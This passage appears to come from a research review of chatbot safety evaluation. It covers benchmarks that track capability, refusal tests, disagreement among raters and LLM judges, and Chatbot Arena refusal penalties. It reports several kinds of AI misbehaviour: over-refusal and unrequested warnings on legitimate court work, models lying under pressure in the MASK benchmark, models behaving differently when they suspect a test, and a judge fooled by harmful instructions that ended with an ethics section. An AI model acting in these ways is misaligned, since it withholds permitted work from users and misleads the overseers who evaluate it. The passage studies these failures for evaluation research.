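The 8,800 correlations don't solve this, because they all involve the same four models. Any two measures that grow with model size will correlate. Even the electricity needed to run each model would probably have correlated strongly with human preference. The results may help a developer choose between sizes, but they are of little use for choosing between two versions of the same size, which is a more common decision.

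The small sample also affects the more elaborate analyses. Schaeffer and colleagues decomposed their table of correlations and found that three underlying dimensions accounted for it. But a Pearson correlation subtracts each measure's average, and four numbers with a fixed average have only three free values, so random scores for four models would also give three dimensions.

The researchers also used linear regression to predict human scores from about 150 benchmark scores. They fitted it to three models and predicted the fourth's scores, leaving out each model in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual scores. With 150 weights and only three models, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. Software usually picks the smallest weights that fit, which makes the prediction for the fourth model a weighted mix of the other three models' human scores. Such a mix can easily come close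 for the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models, because each has both a smaller and a larger relative among the other three. Predicting scores for a chatbot from another company would be a much harder test. The researchers warn that the result may not generalise.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had used more models to study a related question, whether automated safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, is a term for presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety.

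They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then gave each benchmark a weight, chosen so that the weighted totals spread the models out as much as possible. If $z_{ib}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $b$, and $w_b$ is the benchmark's weight, then

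$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_b w_b\, z_{ib}$$

This capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks. It was 4.58 for Llama 3 70B, −1.86 for the smallest Llama 2 Chat model and −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model. A safety benchmark's capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capabilities scores, with scales reversed where necessary so that a higher safety score always means safer.

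| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing facts over common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
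| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. They can still be useful, since people want chatbots that can tell facts from misconceptions. But a developer can raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, so a higher score is poor evidence of safety work. WMDP is linked to general ability just as closely, but in the opposite direction. It tests knowledge and reverses the scale, so a more capable model does worse by default.

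With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be significant, so two of the three jailbreak results (−0.28 and −0.31) could be due to chance.

A small change in how calibration is scored can also greatly change its correlation with accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU in two ways. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a direct measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score correlates more strongly because it adds this gap to a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right.

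### How both findings can hold

Both papers suggest that people tend to prefer more capable chatbots, one through Chatbot Arena's correlation of 0.62 with capability and the other through the Llama 2 results.

The safety results seem to disagree because they measured different things. ETHICS and TruthfulQA consist of questions with correct answers, so knowledge helps. The human safety scores for Llama 2 depended on how a model behaved when someone provoked it. That is closer to the jailbreak and sycophancy tests, on which more capable models also tended to do worse. A more capable model can be better at identifying what is true or right without being more likely to act on it.

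Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested this distinction with a single set of questions. They put each model in a situation that gave it a reason to lie about a fact, such as writing a press statement, then asked about the same fact neutrally to establish what it believed. A model was accurate if its belief was true, and lied if its statement under pressure contradicted its belief. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

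The scoring may explain part of that fall. MASK doesn't count an answer as a lie when the model has no consistent belief about the fact in question. Weak models know less, so they may look more honest than they are. Similarly, the smallest Llama 2 model could look safer than it is if it was not capable enough to write harmful answers that annotators would object to.

### Human preference in larger samples

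Three later projects compared automated scores with human ratings for more than four chatbots. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) collected 776 ratings from people who each talked to a voice assistant for ten minutes. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reduced many benchmarks to eight skills and compared the average skill score with Chatbot Arena ratings. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same NVIDIA model, and visitors voted on the chatbots without knowing which was which.

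| Study | Chatbots | Correlation with human ratings | Needed for significance | Plausible true value (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.3 to 0.98 |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.2 to 0.93 |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 13 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

All three correlations are significant, but their ranges are so wide that the true correlations could be weak or nearly perfect. Gan and colleagues raised their correlation to 0.98 with a regression on well-chosen test items. That regression used only seven chatbots, so it has a milder form of the problem that affected the Llama 2 predictions.

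*RSI Arena* is the most useful check on the Llama 2 study because all ten chatbots had the same starting model and therefore about the same size. Differences in size can't explain the correlation of 0.73. The correlation with human ratings varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.95 for WildBench, in which an LLM judge scores answers to real users' requests, but 0.10 and −0.30 for two competition maths exams.

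The agents then received the votes on their chatbots and had three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten chatbots improved relative to NVIDIA's own version in human ratings adjusted for length and formatting. But the changes in benchmark scores had a correlation of only −0.19 with the changes in ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero. So a benchmark can rank different chatbots fairly well without showing whether an update made one of them better.

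The version trained by the agent MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points on NVIDIA's version but did worse on benchmarks and safety. Its benchmark result fell mostly because many answers no longer ended in the format the scoring software expected. Its score for giving useful help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions had not mentioned safety.

The starting model is another example of a model that seemed safer because it was less capable. It refused 61% of harmful requests, about as many as the chatbots that the agents Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 trained (63% and 64%). But it scored 16.9 for harmful help, against their 34.4 and 31.4, because the answers it did give were seldom useful.

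### Safety in larger samples

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the *Safetywashing* exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly with each other, and some correlated more strongly with general ability. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

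Benchmarks that shared a scoring format were more likely to rank models alike than benchmarks that claimed to measure the same concept. The main patterns held both for models from before October 2024 and for later ones. A word like "bias" can cover several unrelated problems, so weak correlations don't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small sample can mislead researchers. It compares two safety tests for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, and AgentHarm tests whether the model itself carries out harmful tasks. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random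 draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

Wang and colleagues also compared general ability with resistance to jailbreaks. They found a correlation of 0.08 over 21 models and 0.34 over 41, whereas *Safetywashing* had found correlations of −0.28 to −0.43. Wang and colleagues used different jailbreaks and newer models, and the change between their own two samples could be chance, so it isn't clear whether capable models have become harder to jailbreak. Even the sample of 41 is effectively smaller, because the models came from only 12 developers, and models of similar ability differed in safety depending on who had made them.

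## Testing refusals, and who decides what is unsafe

The safety scores in the last section depend on people's decisions about which prompts were harmful and which answers broke the rules. A poor grader can make the measured violation rate several times higher, and in one Google dataset, safety experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on about a third of the conversations.

### How a refusal test works

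*XSTEST*, from 2023, is the classic two-sided test. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a safe sense ("kill time"), while others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime or a historical event. The team then changed a few words in these prompts to make 200 harmful counterparts. There are fewer harmful prompts because, in the four types about discrimination and privacy, each one is the counterpart of two harmless prompts.

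Pairs like these show whether a chatbot responds to the meaning of a request or only to its words. The researchers tested three models, two of them both with and without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. People labelled the answers. A partial refusal mixes a refusal with an answer, for example by calling it unsafe to kill time at an airport and then suggesting ways to do it.

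| Chatbot | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts partly refused | Harmful prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |

GPT-4 was the only one of the five systems that did well on both the harmful and the harmless prompts, though it wouldn't rank first on either set alone. Both versions of Llama 2 would rank first if the test had only the harmful prompts, but they would tie with a program that refuses every message. Mistral without a system prompt would rank first on the harmless prompts alone, although it answered 128 of the 200 harmful ones.

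Combining results on harmful and harmless prompts into one score can still mislead, because the score depends on the mix of prompts. A chatbot that refuses everything would get 44% of the *XSTEST* prompts right (200 of 450), but 90% on a test with nine harmful prompts for every harmless one.

Llama 2's mistakes suggest that it was reacting to particular words. With its original system prompt, it refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed a violent or criminal act in a safe setting, such as a game, and partly refused the other. GPT-4's mistakes were narrower, and 13 of its 16 full refusals were of requests for fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number.

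Röttger and colleagues think developers can reasonably accept some false refusals to prevent harmful answers, even though users tend to vote against refusals. They also warn that failing their test reveals a specific weakness but passing it proves little, since the prompts are short English questions with no earlier conversation.

### Who or what grades the answers

Labelling refusals by hand is slow, so testers often use software. The simplest method is a keyword match, which counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A classifier is a model trained on answers that people have already labelled. An LLM judge needs only a description of what counts as a refusal.

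Röttger and colleagues compared their own labels with those from a keyword match and from GPT-4 as a judge. The table shows each method's violation rate for the same answers, counting partial refusals as refusals.

| Chatbot | People | Keyword match | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 0% | 4.5% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 4% | 12% |
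| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 3.5% | 33% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 64% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

The researchers concluded that both automated methods preserve the ranking of the models. That is true for the harmless prompts and roughly true for the harmful ones, though GPT-4 as a judge gave its own answers the lowest violation rate. But the rates themselves differ widely from those based on human labels. If a developer required a violation rate below 5% for release, four of the five chatbots would pass with human labels, three with the keyword match and none with GPT-4 as the judge.

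The keyword match also mistook some answers for refusals. When someone asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began its answer with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and the software counted this as a refusal. When GPT-4 was used as a judge, it refused to classify 11 of Mistral's answers because they were so harmful, and the researchers had to count them as violations themselves.

### Refusals in criminal-court work

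Newer LLM judges agree closely on what counts as a refusal. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used the majority verdict of three LLM judges, whose kappa for refusals was about 0.98. All three could still share an error, but their labels are a much better starting point than GPT-4's were in 2023.

The study addresses a problem at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe violent and sexual offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add unwanted warnings. *XSTEST* was no longer much use for testing such refusals, since current models largely pass it.

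The researchers searched more than 15,000 public rulings and selected 100 of the most severe passages. They prepared each passage in German, French, Italian and English, using machine translation for the missing versions. They made 13 prompts from each version, varying the task, the language of the instruction and the language of the output. This produced 5,200 prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times. The researchers selected passages by severity because choosing passages that existing models refused would have made the test depend on those models.

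| Model | Refused, summaries | Refused, translations | Warning added, summaries | Warning added, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma almost never refused, so an ordinary refusal test would give it close to full marks. But the model added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. This is a fault in court work because a translation should contain only what the original does, and staff may interpret a remark about a disturbing case as an attempt to influence them. Warnings were harder to grade than refusals, with a kappa of 0.75 to 0.80 among the judges.

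Refusals and warnings also varied with the output language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German. Gemma added warnings to 41% of translations into English and 20–23% of those into the other three languages. About 27% of the variation in outcomes came from models responding differently to the same prompt on different tries, so results from a single run can be misleading.

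Qwen3's perfect record is hard to interpret because every request in the study was legitimate, so the study did not test whether the model refuses unsafe ones. Qwen3 may have recognised ordinary court work, or it may refuse very little, as Mistral did in 2023.

### Raters who disagree about safety

In many conversations, people disagree about whether the chatbot's reply was safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) published 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a Google chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 123 people in the United States to rate the last reply in every conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" marked the reply as unsafe.

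The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. A later study of the same data dropped only 11 and kept 112. No rule reliably identifies careless raters, because a person who calls nearly everything safe may sincerely think so.

Google's safety experts had also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The violation rate is therefore 26 percentage points higher if the experts decide. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so their labels are probably closer to the company's rules, while the raters' labels may be closer to what the public would tolerate.

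Safety ratings also differed by raters' background. In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of Black raters (16 of 23) called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters (9 of 25). The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap isn't typical.

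To measure such differences across all 350 conversations, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, calculated how well the members of each group agreed with each other and how well they agreed with everyone else. Both figures are versions of Krippendorff's alpha. If the first divided by the second is above 1, the group has something of a shared view. The researchers then shuffled the demographic labels among raters many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a result. Five of the ten combinations of race and gender stood out:

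| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", while the ratio for all raters was just under two to one. Only the white men's ratio remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it is based on nine people.

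All the agreement figures are low. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that alpha can look low when a large group rates many conversations and one label is much more common than the others. Even so, two women from the most cohesive group in the table, Latine women, would often disagree about whether a reply was safe. Race and gender explain some of the disagreement, but much of it is between people of the same race and gender.

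Homan and colleagues analysed a larger pool of 252 raters from the United States and India, and found that race and gender mattered mainly in combination. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either gender. This makes it harder to assemble a fair panel, because ten raters could be half women and half White and still consist of five White men and five Asian women.

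### LLM judges against the average rater

When people disagree this much, an LLM judge can't agree with all of them, but its ratings can be close to their average. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had five LLMs rate the same 350 conversations from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe), then correlated these scores with the share of the 112 raters who had called each reply unsafe.

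GPT-4 did best, with a correlation of 0.61 when it wrote a short analysis before giving its score. Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.60 without an analysis. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 scored between 0.45 and 0.57, depending on the prompt. The median human rater's correlation with the average was 0.51. People had given only yes-or-no ratings, so the comparison is fairest when GPT-4's scores are also converted to yes or no. This lowers GPT-4's correlation to 0.59, still higher than that of about four in five raters.

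This makes GPT-4 a better safety rater than most individuals, if matching the average is the goal. But the average of three randomly chosen people did better, with a correlation of 0.72. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain GPT-4's remaining errors. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95, so a judge that tracked public opinion perfectly could have scored close to 1.

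GPT-4 called 27 replies safe that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given bland advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. GPT-4 also called 21 replies unsafe that most raters called safe, and 15 of those contained a stereotype that raters didn't consider harmful or a neutral response to a hateful remark. GPT-4 was therefore more lenient than the raters about advice but stricter about prejudice. Averaging more GPT-4 scores wouldn't change that, though Movva and colleagues think a revised prompt might.

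These 48 disagreements amount to 14% of the conversations, while Google's experts disagreed with the majority on 34%. Even if GPT-4 sided with the experts in all 48 cases, it would still have disagreed with them on 20% of the conversations. This figure is approximate because the two studies kept slightly different raters and treated "unsure" differently. A developer could therefore find GPT-4 fairly reliable or quite unreliable as a judge, depending on whose labels they compared it with.

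Movva and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others. They found no significant difference among the ten groups, but had too little data to rule one out. For instance, the correlation between Latine women's ratings and GPT-4's could have fallen anywhere from 0.44 to 0.64 by chance. Individuals within a group often varied as much as the whole pool did.

Finally, they asked GPT-4 to predict which of two groups would find a conversation more unsafe, pairing White raters with Black, Asian and Latine raters in turn. Its predictions barely correlated with the real differences. Those differences are noisy, though, because each group had about 25 raters. The gap between two groups on a single conversation has a standard error of around 14 percentage points, so even a good predictor would have looked mediocre. Still, near-zero correlations for all three pairs give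 developers no reason to replace a diverse panel with GPT-4's predictions of how that panel would respond.

### Users in delusion or distress

In some conversations, neither a refusal nor a direct answer is safe. Someone in a mental health crisis needs a reply that is kind, doesn't endorse false beliefs and points towards help. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 4,200 simulated conversations. A language model played 30 invented people, each in two versions. One version was in growing distress, and the other had the same distress and a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was conscious.

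An LLM judge scored each reply on three safety measures and four aspects of empathy. To check it, five trained annotators scored 180 of the exchanges, and the researchers compared their scores with those of three LLM judges. The table shows agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Measure | People with each other | LLM judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a delusion | 0.77 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
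| Enabling harm | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Directing the user to help | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| Validating emotions | 0.40 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Encouraging the user to say more | 0.39 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Giving unrequested advice | 0.49 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.29 |

The judges agreed closely with the annotators on safety but poorly on empathy, where the annotators also agreed poorly with each other. On validating emotions, all three judges agreed with the annotators better than the annotators agreed among themselves. A better judge therefore wouldn't help much until annotators share a clearer idea of what they are scoring.

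Some of the study's conclusions are therefore much firmer than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed a delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded users, while three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. A gap that large on a reliable measure is convincing, at least for simulated users. The study also reports that Claude was more dismissive of emotions than GPT-5.5, but that comparison uses the least reliable measure in the table.

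Delusions also made some chatbots less likely to direct users to help. In the most dangerous phase, OLMo 3 7B directed users to help at least once in 66% of conversations with users who were only distressed, but in 22% of those with users who were also deluded. When asked to assess the user's distress first, the models recognised it about equally often whether or not the user was also deluded. So testing whether a chatbot can identify a user at risk doesn't show whether it will act on that.

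Among the open models' replies that validated a deluded user's feelings, 73% to 81% also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. A rater asked only about kindness could have scored many of these replies highly and missed the problem.

### Judging across languages

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. An LLM judge and human annotators labelled the same answers as acceptable or unacceptable. The judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In each of the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on 5% of answers or fewer.

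The judge went wrong most often when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information. One Telugu prompt asked how to run an advertising campaign with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson, without permission. Both models refused the English version. Given the Telugu version, one of them replied in English with step-by-step instructions and a short closing section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section. Poor Telugu can't explain the judge's mistake, because the answer was in English.

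Keyword matching would also have trouble with indirect refusals. Direct refusals can seem impolite in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, and the models tended to avoid them. In Cantonese, the models sometimes described a legal alternative without saying no.

The human labels also had problems. Some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and only one person labelled the Telugu answers. Many of those answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, so here too a chatbot looked safer because it was less capable.

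Whether a prompt counts as harmful can depend on where the user lives. One prompt in the copyright category involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotators were working in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016, so for them the request was no longer harmful. Even an accurate translation of such a prompt can therefore end up testing for false refusals instead of correct ones.

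### Models that suspect a test

All these methods depend on a chatbot behaving the same way in a test as it does with real users. That is becoming harder to take for granted, because recent models sometimes write that they might be in a test.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. But if suspicion makes it more cautious, its measured violation rate will be too low and its false refusal rate too high. Adding more prompts of the same kind wouldn't correct either error. A new version might also have a lower violation rate than the old one partly because it is better at spotting tests, which would distort comparisons between them.

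## Refusals in Chatbot Arena: users against LLM judges

Votes in Chatbot Arena measure how users react when a chatbot refuses their own requests, which refusal tests don't. When one chatbot refused on ethical grounds and the other gave an ordinary answer, users preferred the refusal only 4% of the time. Two LLM judges that compared the same answers rated ethical refusals more favorably than users did, but still usually preferred an ordinary answer.

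### Sorting the refusals

Both findings come from Stefan Pasch of Hankuk University of Foreign Studies. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, started with 57,477 comparisons from Arena and kept the 49,938 with a single prompt and two answers. In longer conversations, users may rephrase a request or try to get around a refusal, which makes their votes harder to interpret.

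Pasch sorted the answers by why the chatbot held back and whether it still attempted the task. The reason could be ethical, as when a chatbot declines to explain how to hack a computer, or technical, as when it has no live data on the price of gold. An answer is a refusal if the chatbot declines the task, and a disclaimer if it states a concern or limitation and then tries to help, for example by warning about gambling before giving a betting formula.

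A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" found about 6,700 comparisons that probably contained a refusal or disclaimer. Pasch labelled both answers in 1,750 of them by hand and used most of these 3,500 answers to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model. On labelled answers not used in training, the classifier picked the correct category out of five 88% of the time.

The classifier may do worse on the full dataset than on the hand-labelled answers. Ordinary answers made up only 41% of the hand-labelled set but 87% of the full dataset, so there are many more of them to mistake for refusals. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of ordinary answers as ethical refusals, those errors would make up about a third of that category. They would also make refusals look more popular than they are, so the true penalty for refusing may be larger than Pasch reports.

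### Win rates and ties

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, compare the same pairs of answers. Like the users, the judges could pick a winner or declare a tie.

| Kind of answer | Number | Users: win | Users: tie | GPT-4o: win | GPT-4o: tie | Llama 3: win | Llama 3: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 31% | 46% | 9% | 50% | 3% |
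| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 28% | 46% | 8% | 49% | 2% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 31% | 43% | 9% | 44% | 3% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 27% | 15% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 39% | 27% | 14% | 24% | 9% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were, but this exaggerates how differently the two judged refusals. The LLM judges declared far fewer ties than users did, so every kind of answer won more often with them. This also matters when both chatbots refuse, because a judge that picks the better-worded refusal gives it a win without it having beaten an answer, while a user who calls a tie gives neither refusal a win. Ethical refusals lost 51% of the time with users and 50% with GPT-4o, so almost all of the difference in their win rates corresponds to a difference in ties.

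Counting a tie as half a win removes most of the distortion, because when both responses are ethical refusals, their scores then average 50% whoever compares them. Calculated this way from the table, ethical refusals score about 29% with users, 41% with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama 3. GPT-4o's gap over users shrinks from 23 percentage points to 12, and Llama 3's from 19 to 6. Technical refusals score about 36% with users, 34% with GPT-4o and 29% with Llama 3, so neither judge rated them more favourably than users did.

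Ties are also hard to interpret. Arena voters can say that both answers are bad (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026), but Pasch's data include only wins, losses and ties. A tie between two refusals may therefore mean that the user disliked both.

Pasch also used regressions to estimate how much a refusal changes the chance of winning or losing compared with an ordinary answer. The regressions adjust for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt, and the other chatbot's type of answer. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

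| Kind of refusal | Outcome | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Win | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Ethical | Loss | +27 | +6 | +16 |
| Technical | Win | −20 | −20 | −29 |
| Technical | Loss | +15 | +18 | +25 |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges did the opposite. This reversal is better evidence of a real difference between users and judges than the raw win rates are, because it also appears when ties count as half a win.

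The difference could easily affect a developer's choice. Suppose a new version of a chatbot answers as well as the old one but refuses an extra 10% of prompts on ethical grounds. Counting ties as half a win, the regressions imply that each extra refusal lowers the new version's expected score on that prompt by about 30 percentage points with users and 9 with GPT-4o. In a head-to-head test, the new version would score about 47% with users (roughly 21 rating points behind) and 49% with GPT-4o (roughly 6 behind). A developer using GPT-4o as the judge would need more than ten times as many comparisons to detect the drop as one relying on users, and could easily miss a rise in the false refusal rate.

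### When users mind less

Users reacted less badly to disclaimers than to refusals. Ethical disclaimers won 38% of the time overall, slightly more than ordinary answers, partly because they were often paired with refusals. Against ordinary answers they won 27% of the time, compared with 4% for ethical refusals and 13% for technical ones.

How ethical refusals fare also seems to depend on the prompt. Pasch ran the prompts that had led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them as harmful. The others included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% on flagged prompts, while on the rest they won 7% and lost 55%.

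Pasch concludes that users accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly inappropriate. But these figures don't adjust for whether the other chatbot also refused. Both chatbots are more likely to refuse a clearly harmful request, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer. The tie rate was also higher on flagged prompts (45%, compared with 38%), as expected if more of those pairs were two refusals.

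The evidence on particular topics is even weaker. Refusals of hateful prompts won 17% of the time, but there were only 41 such refusals. The paper also reports identical results for sexual and violent prompts, which may be a copying error.

Longer ethical refusals won more often, by 9 percentage points per standard deviation of length. The effect was about 8 points across answers of every kind, so this may only reflect users' general preference for long answers. Refusals closer in meaning to the prompt also did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. This gives some support for mentioning what the user asked instead of using a stock phrase, but the gain is tiny compared with the refusal penalty of more than 30 points.

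### Whether judges really favour refusals

LLM judges penalised ethical refusals less than Arena's users did, which Pasch calls a "moderation bias". The judges still did not prefer refusals to answers. The bias is relative to Arena's users, and a judge can look biased in the opposite direction when compared with other people.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs of responses on which human annotators had disagreed. Some pairs, all from prompts designed to test harmlessness, contained a refusal and a response that did what the user asked. An LLM judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of these pairs and the refusal in 18%. The paper also examined 50 WildBench prompts that a model had identified as especially likely to divide people. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to refuse, and WildBench's own LLM judge preferred the compliant response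 every time. A developer whose policy is to refuse whenever some people object to answering would score badly with such a judge.

Another difficulty is that Pasch's comparison changes two things at once. Unlike the LLM judges, the users were human, and they had also asked the questions and presumably wanted answers. People with no personal stake in the answers might, like the LLM judges, be more lenient towards refusals than the users were.

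*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It used software to find recurring differences between paired answers and estimate how each affected people's choices. In Arena, refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points at equal length, which is close to Pasch's estimate. But in HH-RLHF, a collection of choices that Anthropic gathered from paid workers, the penalty fell on answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Their win rate was 14 percentage points lower than it would have been if workers were indifferent.

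The paid workers saw more deliberately harmful prompts, which may explain part of the contrast. Having paid raters judge the same Arena pairs would be a better test. If they were as lenient toward refusals as GPT-4o, the gap Pasch found would be mostly between people who wanted an answer and everyone else.

Both of Pasch's judges date from 2024 and are far behind current models. No one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer judges, so it isn't known whether the leniency has changed.

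### Biased judges, or users who don't bear the cost

Pasch deliberately takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right. One reading is that the judges are biased. Their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests, so they may approve of other chatbots' refusals even when refusing makes no sense. If developers use these judges to train new chatbots, each generation could refuse more often than users want. Pasch thinks safety training is a likely cause of the judges' preference but didn't observe how either judge was trained, so the study can't establish this.

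Alternatively, users may undervalue refusals because the benefits go to other people. Someone who asks for help with a scam gains from an answer, while the intended victim has no vote. Arena's votes give this some support. *EvalTree* (2025) looked at pairs in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only one answer as toxic. Voters preferred the flagged answer 51% of the time and the other answer 28% of the time, and the rest were ties.

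These votes can also make new models less safe. Movva and colleagues used Arena votes to train a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices and scores answers while a chatbot is in training. On the safety questions in a standard test, it picked the right answer only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After the researchers reversed up to 1,000 votes in which users had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other skills such as maths.

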